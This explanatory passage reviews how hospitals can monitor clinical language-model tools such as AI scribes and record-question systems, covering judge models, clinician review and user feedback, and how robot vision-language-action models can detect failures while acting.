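Kellogg and colleagues argue that language models need a different approach because developers did not fit them to any one patient population. They propose monitoring each capability, such as summarising, translating or extracting information, across all the tasks that use it. Automated checks would screen most outputs, and people would review the flagged ones.

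Their premise is sound, but it does not undermine formal testing. A performance test compares a system's current results with its earlier ones, so it works whether or not the model was ever fitted to the hospital's patients. Kellogg and colleagues themselves expect language models to behave differently across populations in ways that are hard to predict. If reviewers mark each summary as acceptable or not, the hospital has the yes-or-no outcome that Dolin and colleagues' tests require. The remaining disagreement is about which outputs to group together.

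Kellogg and colleagues support pooling with a hypothetical example of three summarising tasks whose scattered complaints together reveal a shared problem with long inputs. The CUSUM calculation shows when pooling would work. If a fault raises the error rate from 2% to 4% in all three tasks, a pooled monitor needs about 630 labelled cases in total, or 210 from each task, while separate monitors would need about 630 from each.

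Pooling delays detection when a fault affects only one task. If the three tasks are equally common and one task's error rate rises from 2% to 4%, the pooled rate rises to only 2.7%. That is below the 2.9% at which this CUSUM starts to climb, so the pooled monitor would probably not raise an alarm for a long time. A separate monitor for the faulty task would still raise one after about 630 of that task's cases. Running both kinds of monitor covers faults shared across tasks as well as faults in a single task, but produces more false alarms.

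Pooling feedback can also mix ratings made by different standards. Unell and colleagues tried to predict which answers users would reject. Their predictions reached an AUROC of 0.719 when they used the user's profession, the user's department and the model as well as the text of the question, 16% higher than with the text alone. They conclude that standards for rejecting an answer vary between departments and professions. A hospital that pooled thumbs-down ratings could therefore get an alarm just because a more critical department had started using the system. Comparing each task with its own baseline before pooling reduces this risk.

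Neither paper tests its proposal on a deployed language model. Kellogg and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds for their measures still have to be worked out, that one fix may not suit every task, and that very high-risk uses will probably still need their own monitoring.

### What can be watched without labels

A hospital with few labels still has plenty of other data to monitor. It can track embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar texts have similar numbers. It can also count refusals, measure output length and record how much clinicians edit the outputs. These are all proxies, since none directly measures whether an output was right.

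Zhou and colleagues tried such monitoring on an AI scribe at the University of California, San Francisco, using the scribe's drafts and clinicians' edits from the 60 days before and after a known update in the rheumatology department. Some monitors tracked a measure chosen in advance. Others learned from recent notes what seemed to be changing and bet that the next note would show the same change. They did this using either embeddings or yes-or-no questions generated by a language model. The monitors that learned raised alarms substantially faster than those with a preset measure, and the ones using embeddings were among the fastest.

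The question-based monitor was slower but gave more useful explanations. It showed that clinicians were making fewer edits to restructure notes or remove unnecessary content. Many rheumatologists said the update had made the notes better organised and more precise about medication. The alarm had correctly detected a change, which was an improvement.

Without the rheumatologists' comments, the fall in edits would have been hard to interpret. Clinicians edit less when drafts improve, but they may also do so when they come to trust the software and stop reading carefully. The other proxies are just as ambiguous. Shorter notes may contain less padding or leave out an allergy. A rise in refusals may come from a new safety filter or from patients asking riskier questions.

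A monitor can flag changes inside a model that don't affect its output. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered the numbers inside two chest X-ray classifiers in directions that the final layer ignores, so their outputs stayed the same. A monitor of those internal numbers flagged all six alterations, while a monitor of the outputs flagged none.

The researchers then applied 30 changes to the images, such as blur and altered brightness. The internal monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. The internal signals predicted the loss of accuracy in the models' probabilities no better than a constant guess, while some output signals did better. But for one measure of how well the models ranked patients, an internal signal was the best predictor. The most useful signal therefore depended on the kind of harm. These were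 image classifiers that had failed the researchers' own quality threshold, so the percentages may not carry over to language models.

Unlabelled data alone cannot show how often a model is wrong, however much of it is collected. Two hospitals could have identical prompts and outputs but different error rates because only one has adopted a new guideline. Any calculation that uses only the prompts and outputs would give the same result for both. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) stresses that performance cannot be estimated without labels unless assumptions are made about the kind of shift.

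There is little evidence of how well monitoring works in live systems. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 78 sources that presented a monitoring approach or tool. Forty-five included no formal evaluation, and only nine evaluated monitoring in live production.

A hospital can still use proxies to choose which outputs people should review first, but it must then correct its error estimate for that selection. Suppose an embedding monitor flags 200 of 10,000 notes as unusual. Reviewers read all 200 and find 20 errors, then read a random 100 of the other 9,800 and find two. The raw error rate among the notes they read is 22 in 300, or 7.3%. Weighting each group by its share of all 10,000 notes gives an estimate of 2.2%. Feeding the raw results into a CUSUM designed for a 2% baseline would probably trigger an alarm even though little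 or nothing had changed.

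## Checking outputs in clinical use

In a hypothetical visit, a 70-year-old woman sees her doctor with her daughter in the room. An AI scribe drafts the note and makes four mistakes. It records clear lungs, although the doctor never listened to her chest. It leaves out her dizziness on standing. It lists warfarin, a blood thinner she stopped taking two years ago, as a current medicine. And it records that she had a stroke, although it was her mother who had one.

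Real drafts contain similar mistakes. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) quotes a clinician who complained that a scribe had recorded a patient's account of her father's psychiatric problems as her own history. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a scribe that added "Advice: continue chemotherapy" to a draft after the patient talked about their cancer history. The same scribe replaced pantoprazole, a stomach medicine, with the Dutch word for plant care.

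A draft may pass through several checks. Software can compare it with its source, and a judge model can grade it. The clinician edits and signs it, an expert may later review it as part of a sample, and users or patients may report a problem. The table's entries are expectations based on how each check works, not measured rates.

| Check | Invented lung examination | Missing dizziness | Old warfarin listed as current | Mother's stroke |
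| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparison with the source | Likely to catch | Misses, unless it also searches the source for missing facts | May miss, because an old note mentions the drug | Misses if the transcript names the wrong speaker |
| Judge model | May catch if it has the source | Needs a list of required facts | Needs dated records | Needs correct speaker labels |
| Clinician who saw the patient | Can catch from memory | Easy to overlook | Catches if they know her medicines | Can catch from memory |
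| Expert with the recording and chart | Likely to catch, in sampled notes only | Likely to catch, in sampled notes only | Likely to catch, in sampled notes only | Likely to catch, in sampled notes only |
| Later feedback | Rarely catches | May come only after harm | A pharmacist or the patient may notice | The patient may notice |

### Comparing a draft with its source

Software checks a draft against its source by splitting the text into single claims and labeling each one as supported, contradicted or not found. The source is the recording for a visit note and the chart for an answer about a patient's history. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that used this method on summaries of hospital stays. The language model doing the checking agreed with experts on 89% of 13,290 claims.

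Checking every claim in a model-written clinical note against the source can find unsupported claims but not omissions. Finding omissions requires a list of facts the note must include, as in a regression suite, and a long chart contains thousands of facts that could belong on that list.

The software can miss an outdated claim because older records still support it. For example, a three-year-old letter supports the statement that a patient takes warfarin. The software catches the error only if it compares dates and finds the later note recording that the drug was stopped.

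The comparison must also use the original source, not just the text the system gave the model. If retrieval software fetched another patient's letter, a summary could match that letter perfectly and still describe the wrong patient. Shah, Hines and colleagues list the mixing of one patient's data with another's among the problems that needed longer investigation, and say the cause is unclear. Their scribe, Hyperscribe, logs each step from recording to chart entry, which helps engineers find where an error entered.

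### How far to trust a judge model

Li and colleagues reviewed 134 healthcare studies that used a judge model. Some reported how well the judge's verdicts matched those of human experts.

| Measure | Studies | Range | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of verdicts that agree | 13 | 0.66 to 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59 to 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Correlation between scores | 13 | 0.40 to 0.94 | 0.69 |

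Cohen's kappa adjusts for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. In one of the reviewed studies, the judge agreed with experts 80% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.59, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 51% agreement. The adjustment is especially important when errors are rare. If 5% of notes contain a serious error, a judge that passes every note agrees with the experts 95% of the time and has a kappa of zero.

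The result also depends on which expert judgments count as correct. One judge matched at least one expert in 83% of cases but the majority of experts in only 51%. A hospital should therefore ask how many serious errors the judge caught and how the experts defined a serious error.

Model judges tend to agree with experts more often on narrow tasks with explicit criteria than on open-ended ones such as grading counselling. They can also rate inaccurate writing as accurate because it is fluent. In one study of clinical summaries, judges were poor at detecting invented facts, and on some measures their scores tracked expert ratings less closely than BERTScore, an older automatic measure of text similarity. Another judge's kappa fell from 0.78 to 0.24 when researchers altered the medical concepts it had to check.

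A judge may make the same mistakes as the model it grades. If a model confuses two similar drug names when writing a note, a judge from the same family may confuse them when checking it. OpenAI models served as judges in 90 of the 134 studies. Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, recommend using a judge from a different model family where possible. Most of them work for Google, which develops such models. Using a different family reduces the risk but may not remove it, since developers train their models on much of the same text.

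Good results at one hospital may not carry over to another with different patients, record software and writing habits. One group of judges also did worse and cost more to run in Kinyarwanda than in English. Each hospital therefore needs its own clinicians to grade a sample of its notes. Li and colleagues suggest first running the judge silently on live cases, a form of shadow deployment. Most of the evidence they found came from archived cases, and the most common judge was GPT-4o, now an old model. Newer judges may well do better, but a hospital can't assume that an older judge's agreement figure applies to them.

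The hospital must also revalidate the judge whenever the judge changes. Suppose 5% of notes contain a serious error, and the judge catches 60% of these and wrongly flags 2% of sound notes, so it flags 4.9% of all notes. After an update, it catches 85% of the notes with serious errors and wrongly flags 4% of sound notes, so it flags 8.1% of all notes. The scribe appears to have become much worse, although its notes have not changed.

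If *q* is the share of notes flagged, *s* the judge's sensitivity and *f* its false-alarm rate, the true share of faulty notes is

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

Both versions of the judge give 5%. This correction requires up-to-date values of *s* and *f*, which the hospital can estimate by running the old and new judges on the same clinician-graded notes. Using a snapshot of the judge gives the hospital time to run this test. The hospital should also repeat the test when clinical guidelines change, because the judge may still apply the old ones.

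### Test sets that can be refreshed

Clinicians can spend hundreds of hours writing a test set that soon goes out of date. Models may see the questions during training, and hospitals change how they keep records. Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026), in *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*, had clinicians validate the software that writes the questions, so that a hospital can rerun it on new records. Their test set is called BRIE, and its questions are ones a doctor might ask when admitting a patient. It works in three steps:

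1. A language model extracts dated facts from all the patient's notes before the admission and removes duplicates.
2. The model reads the admission note to see what matters now, then writes questions and answers supported only by the earlier facts.
3. A judge model splits each tested system's reply into facts and compares them with the reference answer.

Fifteen physicians reviewed 675 questions about 68 Stanford patients. They judged about 84% of the questions clinically relevant and 90% of the answers complete. The final set contains 508 of the questions.

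Cahoon and colleagues then tested nine models with several ways of searching the record. The best combination, with Claude Opus 4.7, included 78% of the reference facts in its replies, and the worst included 28%. The models mainly failed by omitting facts and rarely invented them. In a sample of 50 questions, an automated check found support in the chart for 99.2% of the facts in their replies.

Some of these omissions reflect disagreement about what the question covered. For 87 of 100 sampled questions, physicians accepted at least one other interpretation as valid. Scoring each reply against the most favourable interpretation raised the average share of facts found by 12 percentage points. BRIE also weights every fact equally, so a missing allergy lowers the score no more than a missing date does.

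The models performed worst when the answer came from several visits or from far back in the record. When asked about a patient's most recent urinary infection, one model mixed up separate admissions and missed the laboratory report naming the bacterium. Systems that gave the model as many recent notes as would fit found a share of the facts that was 16 percentage points lower when some of the evidence was more than 180,000 tokens back. Systems that searched the record showed no significant drop, but they still had trouble combining information from several visits.

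To test the refresh, Cahoon and colleagues generated 1,000 questions from admissions in 2026, two years after the latest admissions in the original set. Qwen 3.5 27B found 73% of the facts in the original set and 70% in the new one. A hospital that had updated its model at the same time could have mistaken this drop for a regression, unless it ran both versions of the model on the same questions.

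Clinicians did not review the 2026 questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the facts and wrote the questions, and it was also one of the models tested. Any fact it failed to extract could not appear in a reference answer. The judge agreed only moderately with two human annotators on whether replies contained the reference facts (kappas of 0.51 and 0.60), but the annotators agreed with each other about as well (0.61). All the records came from Stanford, so another hospital would need to check the generator on its own records.

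### Whether the clinician catches the error

Hospitals treat AI notes as drafts and expect clinicians to correct them before signing. *From authoring to editing* (Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg, 2026) points out that this works only if clinicians can recognise the errors and actually review the notes. It argues that published studies have established neither condition. The studies mostly measure time and workload. In one evaluation across five academic health centres, clinicians who adopted AI scribes saved an average of 13 minutes in the record system per eight hours of scheduled time, and resident physicians saved 94. These savings could come from less typing or from less careful review.

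Human review can remove many errors. *For the record* reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. This result may not apply to language models, because a reviewer can spot a nonsense phrase about plant care more easily than an invented lung examination that reads like a real one. *For the record* adds that omissions are particularly hard to find because nothing on the page looks wrong.

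Clinicians in a simulation needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft carefully. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would spend 90 minutes editing, which gives busy clinicians good reason to skim.

Studies of other software show that people can rely on it too much. Ekstrom (2026), in *Beyond Time Saved*, cites a study of prescribing software in which clinicians abandoned a correct judgement in about 5% of cases after receiving wrong advice. Ekstrom also examined six published evaluations of AI scribes in real practice, none of which measured over-reliance, and considers harm from over-reliance on scribes plausible but not established. Some errors in a scribe's note should be easier to spot than errors in a drug recommendation, because the note describes a visit the clinician attended.

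A clinician who asks a language model about an unfamiliar patient's record can't check the answer from memory. They have to open the original notes, and a link beside each statement does not help them find a fact that the answer left out.

Counting edits does not show how many errors clinicians catch. In *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, said they edited drafts to correct facts, but also to reduce legal risk and meet billing rules. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* notes that few studies have compared real drafts with the versions clinicians signed.

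Ekstrom proposes that clinicians write or dictate a brief note of their own for about 1 in 20 encounters before they look at the AI scribe's draft, because a clinician who has read the draft may repeat its omissions. Someone who sees 20 patients a day would write one such note daily, or about 20 a month. If the scribe left out something important in one note in ten, the clinician would have an 88% chance of seeing at least one example in a month. If it did so in one note in 100, the chance would be only 18%, but fifty clinicians who pooled their comparisons would see about ten examples a month.

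Ekstrom also recommends extra checks on first consultations, serious diagnoses and conversations that involve family members. Small practices could send anonymised notes to a shared group of trained reviewers, since they have too few patients to measure rare errors alone.

A hospital can estimate how many errors clinicians miss by planting some in draft notes. Raka and colleagues propose simulated visits after which trainees correct drafts that contain known mistakes. The trainees also rate how thorough they think their review was, so that they can compare their confidence with the result. If, for example, clinicians find 60% of the planted omissions and 4% of real drafts have a serious omission, about 1.6% of signed notes would still have one. The true figure may be higher, since people probably look harder when they know they are being tested.

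Raka and colleagues also want trainees to keep writing some notes without AI. This preserves a skill they need to judge a draft, and that everyone will need if the hospital has to withdraw the scribe.

### Expert review of a sample

Reviewers who were not at the visit can check a note against the recording instead of relying on the treating clinician's memory. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) used 97 recorded visits from October 2024. For each visit, a specialist wrote a note from the same recording and transcript that the AI scribe used. Two reviewers then graded both notes without knowing which one the AI had written.

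Reviewers found invented content in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes. They rated the AI notes more thorough but less accurate and much less concise. They preferred the AI note in 47% of comparisons and the physician's note in 39%, so a hospital that asked reviewers only which note they preferred would have chosen the AI notes despite their higher rate of invented content.

Several things limit these results. The research team included staff of Suki AI, which makes the scribe. Only 126 of 930 screened visits met the study's conditions, which excluded encounters in other languages and very poor recordings. One physician wrote all the comparison notes for each specialty, so the results partly reflect the habits of five people. The physicians' 20% also matters for the 1-in-20 check, because when a clinician's own note and the AI draft disagree, the draft may be the correct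 one. Someone should check the recording if the hospital has kept it.

The 31% looks far higher than the rates of 1% to 3% mentioned in *Beyond human ears*, which explains that studies define hallucinations differently. Counting by note instead of by sentence can also raise the rate a lot. If each sentence independently had a 1.5% chance of containing an invention, a 25-sentence note would have a 31% chance of containing at least one.

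Reviewers should record how serious an error is as well as how often it occurs. In the pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and evaluated 356 of them. They looked for accidental inclusions, omissions, hallucinations and bias, and rated from 0 to 5 how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it. With such ratings, a hospital can distinguish 20 wrong doses in a month from 20 wrong dates.

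### What a thumbs-down means

A hospital may learn what clinicians thought of a model's answers after they have used them. Unell and colleagues studied a language-model system built into an academic medical centre's health record, with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each answer. Between September 2025 and April 2026, users had 74,729 interactions with the system and rated 1,196 of them. The researchers kept only the first question of each conversation and removed test entries and incomplete records, which left 878 ratings. A third of these were thumbs-down.

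Unell and colleagues used the ratings to predict, before the system wrote an answer, whether the user would reject it. A hospital could use such a prediction to make the system abstain from answering, or to trigger guardrails such as a warning or an extra check. They trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on the first eight weeks of ratings and used the next four to choose its settings. They then tested it over 19 weeks, adding each week's ratings to the training data after predicting them.

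The predictor had an AUROC of 0.719 (95% confidence interval 0.670 to 0.767). It still reached 0.715 without the text of the question, using the user's profession and department and the model that would answer. GPT-4.1, used as a judge to make the same prediction, did little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.53 at best.

The test period had 427 rated questions, and users rejected the answers to 168 of them. The table shows four possible thresholds.

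| Setting | Questions flagged | Rejections caught | Share of flags that were rejections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abstain | 25 | 22 (13%) | 88% |
| Balanced | 263 | 138 (82%) | 52% |
| Guardrails | 346 | 158 (94%) | 46% |
| Most sensitive guardrails | 415 | 167 (99%) | 40% |

At the abstaining threshold, the system would have withheld only three answers that users accepted, but it would have given 146 that they rejected. The most sensitive setting flagged 97% of questions and missed only one rejected answer. Flagging every question would have been almost as precise, at 39%, so a hospital that wanted this level of protection could check every answer instead.

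These precision figures apply only to answers that users chose to rate. If users would reject 5% of all answers and the predictor's error rates stayed the same, users would have rejected only about 37% of the answers withheld at the abstaining threshold. Nobody knows the true rejection rate, because users left most answers unrated.

A rejection may mean the answer was wrong, incomplete or not what the user wanted. One cardiologist complained of false information. Another rejected a summary that left out a pacemaker, earlier stents and the reason for admission. Many users gave no reason. In cardiology, physicians rejected 9 of the 10 answers they rated, while nurse practitioners rejected 1 of 40. Unell and colleagues suggest that physicians wanted more detail, and the two groups also asked different questions.

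Acceptance does not show that an answer was right. A nurse who asks for a summary of an unfamiliar chart may give a thumbs-up to a clear answer that leaves out an allergy. The predictor learns from these ratings, so it cannot learn to detect errors that users miss.

The people who give feedback also differ from those who don't. Registered nurses rated answers more often than their share of use would suggest, while residents used the system frequently but supplied only 21 of the 878 ratings. Unell and colleagues suggest asking for feedback directly from groups that rarely volunteer it.

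### When complaints become a smaller share of feedback

Canvas Medical, which sells health-record software, tracked feedback on its scribe Hyperscribe between September and December 2025. Shah, Hines and colleagues analysed 107 comments from clinicians. Error reports fell from 78.6% of the feedback in September to 30.0% in December, while positive comments rose from 14.3% to 45.0%. During this time, engineers rewrote prompts, changed the speech-recognition service and let users specify how they wanted their notes.

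The share of comments reporting errors fell between September and December, so clinicians who wrote in reported fewer problems relative to praise, but the error rate in the notes may not have changed. With 40 complaints in each month, the share would fall from 80% to 30% if the total number of comments rose from 50 to 133. It would also fall if the unhappiest clinicians stopped using the scribe or gave up reporting errors. The paper does not give the number of comments or notes in each month, and its percentages would fit as few as 11 error reports among 14 comments in September and 6 among 20 in December. Grading a random sample of notes in the same way each month would show whether the error rate had fallen.

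Matching particular fixes to particular complaints gives somewhat stronger evidence. Eight comments were about statements attributed to the wrong speaker. The team rewrote the instructions to separate patient, clinician and family, and later received only two such comments. Those numbers are small, and the change of speech-recognition service may explain part of the drop.

Canvas also ran seven versions of the scribe on 823 test cases, scoring the notes with a judge model and checklists written by clinicians. Four versions, including three with changes to prompts and output formats, had median scores of 83% to 84%. The median rose to about 95% when the team adopted newer language models. This suggests the newer models improved the notes more than the engineers' other changes did, although the test can't show what caused the change in feedback.

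Four of the nine authors are employees or contractors of Canvas and developed Hyperscribe, and the other five helped evaluate it. Canvas funded the work. The comments came from early adopters, who may be unusually willing to give feedback.

Feedback revealed problems that the scored test cases could not, because the checklists graded only the scribe's finished notes. Twenty-two comments concerned the controls and workflow. For example, users could not stop a recording while it was paused.

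## Detecting failure while a robot is acting

A robot's outputs take effect as soon as its motors turn, whereas a clinician can correct a draft note before signing it. A robot's monitor therefore has to raise an alarm during the task, early enough for a person or another program to intervene.

### The control loop

A vision-language-action model controls a robot in a loop. It computes a short sequence of movements, called an action chunk. The robot carries out only the first part of each chunk before the cameras take new images and the model computes the next one.

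Suppose a chunk contains 50 actions, the robot performs 50 actions a second, and the model computes a new chunk after every 25 actions. The model then plans one second ahead but gets a new observation only twice a second. The 25 unused actions from the old chunk cover the same half-second as the first 25 of the new one, so a monitor can compare the two plans.

The loop also delays detection. If a glass begins to slip just after the cameras take a picture, the model gets no sign of it for half a second, and then has to compute the next chunk. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) measured 77 milliseconds per chunk for π0.5, a model with 3.6 billion parameters, and 136 milliseconds for X-VLA, a smaller model. A monitor that relies on π0.5's plans or internal numbers could therefore wait almost 0.6 seconds for any evidence of the slip. In that time, an arm moving at half a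 metre a second travels 29 centimetres, before it starts to brake.

The acceptable delay in detecting a failure depends on how soon the failure becomes irreversible. An alarm's lead time is the time left before that point. For example, a robot can save a slipping glass by tightening its grip, but only before the glass falls. An alarm after the fall can still stop the robot from making things worse.

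*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) divides failures by urgency. A robot that behaves erratically, for example by switching back and forth between two plans, may hit something within moments. A robot that stalls, drifts away or puts an object in the wrong place usually leaves more time, so a slower check is enough. But a robot moving smoothly could also cause immediate harm, for example by lowering a heavy part onto someone's hand.

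### Comparing successive plans

Agia and colleagues built Sentinel, a monitor that uses a fast check for erratic behaviour and a slow one for lack of progress. They designed it for diffusion policies, robot models that turn random noise into a sequence of movements through repeated small corrections.

The fast check compares successive chunks where they overlap. Subtracting one chunk from the next would raise false alarms, because a model may plan to pass an obstacle on the left in one chunk and on the right in the next, and either route may be fine. Sentinel instead draws many possible chunks each time and measures the statistical distance *D* between the old group and the new one. It then adds up the distances since the start of the run:

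*η*ₜ = *D*₁ + *D*₂ + … + *D*ₜ.

An alarm sounds when the total exceeds a threshold based on successful runs. Because the distances accumulate, slight but persistent jitter can trigger an alarm even if no single change of plan is large. But a slow, successful run also builds up a higher total.

For the slow check, Sentinel sends OpenAI's GPT-4o a description of the task, frames from the video so far, the elapsed time and the time limit. GPT-4o then judges whether the robot is failing, which took 14 seconds on average. The video was essential, because GPT-4o classified every run in one simulated task as a failure when given only one image.

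In simulations where most failures came from steady but unproductive movement, comparing chunks caught only 44% of them. Adding the video check raised this to 93% but also raised the false-alarm rate by 7 percentage points. Agia and colleagues also tested Sentinel on a real robot pushing a chair, with ten failed and ten successful runs. The chunk comparison caught eight failures, the video check caught nine, and the two together caught all ten, with one false alarm. With only ten failures, the true detection rate could still be as low as 74%, by the exact formula behind the rule of three.

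Drawing many chunks takes a lot of computation with larger models. *SAFE* reports that drawing ten chunks instead of one made π0 about 1.5 times slower and π0-FAST 2.2 times slower. A slower model acts on older images, so this monitoring can make the robot perform worse.

### Reading the model's internal features

SAFE avoids the extra chunks by using numbers that the model has already computed. It takes the values in the model's last layer, just before the model converts them into movements, and feeds them to a small neural network that estimates whether the run is failing. This takes less than a millisecond. In one version, the score is

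*s*ₜ = *σ*(*g*(*e*₁)) + *σ*(*g*(*e*₂)) + … + *σ*(*g*(*e*ₜ)),

where *e* stands for the internal values at each step, *g* is the small network and *σ* squeezes its output to between 0 and 1. The network learns from runs that people or a simulator have labelled as successes or failures.

A detector trained on some tasks may also work on others if failures on different tasks look alike inside the model. This was largely true in simulation, where the average AUROC was 0.81 on the training tasks and 0.78 on new ones. The researchers then collected 30 successful and 30 failed runs on each of 13 tasks with a real robot arm, and held back three tasks at a time for testing. AUROC was 0.87 on the training tasks but only 0.64 on the new ones. They suspect that the real tasks were more varied than the simulated ones and failed in less similar ways.

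Simulation can also make a detector look better than it is. In the LIBERO simulator, a run ends as soon as the robot succeeds, so failed runs last longer. A detector that only counted time steps would separate failed runs from successful ones perfectly. The researchers prevented this by scoring all runs of a task at the length of the shortest one.

With π0-FAST in simulation, SAFE flagged 40% of the failures after the first step. The robot had barely moved by then, so the detector was probably responding to a difficult task or starting position. Such a warning could help an operator decide whether to start a run, but it wouldn't show that SAFE can detect a problem that develops during the run, such as a loosening grip.

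SAFE needs examples of failure, which are slow to collect and can be dangerous to produce. Each of its detectors is also specific to one model. The researchers had to train separate detectors for two versions of π0 fitted to different robots, because the versions' internal features differed. A robot maker should expect to retest such a detector after every model update, because an update can change those features. Fine-tuning broke many of the activation monitors in Duan's experiments for the same reason.

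### Finding the moment of failure

A robot may pick up a carrot correctly and then drop it beside the bowl. SAFE's training labels the whole run as a failure, so the network learns to treat the successful grasp as a sign of failure. Marking the moment of failure by hand would fix this but take a lot of work. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a detector to find that moment from whole-run labels.

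Their training has two rules. One compares a failed run with a successful run and looks only at the highest score in each. The penalty is

max(0, *m* − max *s*(failed) + max *s*(successful)),

which falls to zero once the failed run's peak is higher by a margin *m*. This lets the detector give the successful grasp a low score, as long as it gives some part of the failed run a high one. The other rule finds the point in a failed run where the score rises most sharply, and requires the average score after that point to be higher than the average before it.

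In a controlled comparison, this training achieved balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) about 19 percentage points higher than training that gave every step the whole run's label. On a real arm running π0.5, the detector reached 91% on new block-handling tasks and 97% on new kitchen tasks, while SAFE, retrained on the same data, reached 80% and 88%. SAFE was slightly better on the block tasks used for training, with 99% against 97%.

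Park and colleagues also used an open vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, as a monitor to judge the video so far. It took 2.3 seconds per check and had a balanced accuracy of 71%, compared with 84% for their detector, which took one millisecond.

Operators would have to accept many false alarms to get the published accuracies. Park and colleagues averaged their results over thresholds meant to stop 15%, 20% or 25% of successful runs. If one run in 25 failed and the detector caught every failure, a 20% false-alarm rate would produce nearly five false alarms for each real failure. The method also needs failed runs for training, and because it looks for a sharp rise in the score, it may work less well on failures that develop gradually.

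### Detection without examples of failure

Seligmann and colleagues' detector, VLA-FAIL, learns only from the data used to adapt the model to its tasks. It combines two scores and raises an alarm if either crosses its own threshold.

One score measures how unusual the model's internal features are. If *f* is the current set of features, *μ* their average in the training data and *Σ* a matrix describing how they normally vary together, the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance:

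*d*² = (*f* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*f* − *μ*).

This gives rarer deviations more weight. If features vary independently, one that normally varies by 0.1 adds 25 to the score when it moves by 0.5, while one that normally varies by 5 adds only 0.01 for the same movement. VLA-FAIL calculates the distance separately for each position in the chunk and uses the largest. π0.5 and X-VLA build each chunk from random noise, so their features change even when the scene doesn't. To remove this variation, VLA-FAIL uses the same stored noise at every check.

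The other score is a version of Sentinel's chunk comparison that takes less computation. It takes the actual old and new chunks, finds the average gap between their planned gripper positions, and divides it by how far the gripper is due to move. A one-centimetre gap therefore counts ten times as much during a two-centimetre adjustment as during a 20-centimetre reach. Since a robot may change its plan once for a good reason, the detector smooths this score, with each new value making up a tenth of the smoothed score. After a lasting jump in disagreement, the smoothed score takes seven updates to get halfway to its new level, which is more than three seconds at two chunks a second.

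Comparing chunks worked well when the robot made jerky movements, while the feature distance was better when the robot kept repeating a failed attempt or fell back on a movement that didn't suit the scene. Together, the two scores add one to three milliseconds per chunk.

Checks on a robot's features and movements can both miss a robot that smoothly does the wrong thing. Seligmann and colleagues give the examples of a robot that stops too early or ignores its instruction. Fei and colleagues' tests with changed instructions showed that ignoring instructions is a realistic problem. The robot's features and movements could both look normal while it picked up the wrong bottle. Detecting that error requires comparing the scene with the instruction, as Sentinel's video check does.

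### Monitoring only the movements

Some robot makers buy a model that gives them no access to its internal features, but they can still log the commands it sends to the motors. In *How VLAs Fail Differently*, Gupta (2026) tested three robot models in simulation to see which patterns in those commands are associated with failure. The models had between 37.5 million and 262 million parameters, far fewer than π0.5.

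The best signal of failure was how often a joint's commanded movement changed direction. Counting these reversals over a whole run separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.93. Counting how often the commands exceeded a speed limit gave 0.41 to 0.69. For one model, runs with more speed violations were slightly more likely to succeed, because successful runs involved larger movements. Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, worked well for a model that picks movements from a fixed set (0.88) but not for one that produces smooth paths (0.41), so an operator would have to choose the signal to suit the model. Speed limits can still protect people nearby, but these tests did not measure that.

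The calculation takes 13 microseconds, but the results don't show how early it could raise an alarm, because the counts cover the whole run, including any flailing after the task had failed.

Gupta describes a CUSUM for use during a run, the same kind of running total used to track error rates. Each action among the most unusual 5% adds 0.95 to the total, and every other action subtracts 0.05. These changes cancel out on average when the robot is working normally, so the total does not tend to return to zero. If successive actions were independent and the alarm threshold were 5, a false alarm would occur roughly every 600 actions, or once a minute at ten actions a second. Subtracting slightly more for each ordinary action would make false alarms much rarer. Gupta gives no test results for this alarm.

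### Watching how the objects move

A robot's movements can look normal while the object in its gripper is slipping. RC-NF, the detector by Zhou and colleagues that responds within 100 milliseconds, tracks the objects as well as the arm. Software outlines the relevant objects in the camera video and places a grid of points on each one. RC-NF combines the recent paths of these points with the positions of the robot's joints, the position of its gripper, and a code for the task.

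RC-NF is a normalizing flow, a reversible function that converts complicated data into a simple bell-shaped distribution. It learns from successful demonstrations how the objects should move given what the robot is doing. If *x* is the observed motion, *c* the robot's state and task, and *z* the converted motion, then

log *p*(*x* | *c*) = log *p*(*z* | *c*) + log |det(∂*z*/∂*x*)|.

The last term corrects for how much the function stretches or squeezes the data. The anomaly score is −log *p*(*x* | *c*), so it rises as the motion becomes less probable. Motion that the function maps to a distance *d* from the centre of the bell curve adds *d*²/2 to the score, apart from the correction term.

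In simulation, Zhou and colleagues introduced faults at known moments. RC-NF had an AUROC of 0.93 when the gripper stayed open instead of closing, 0.92 when the object slipped, and 0.97 when the robot moved a book towards the wrong compartment. Without information about the robot's own state, AUROC for the open gripper fell to 0.63, because an object that the robot never picked up sits still.

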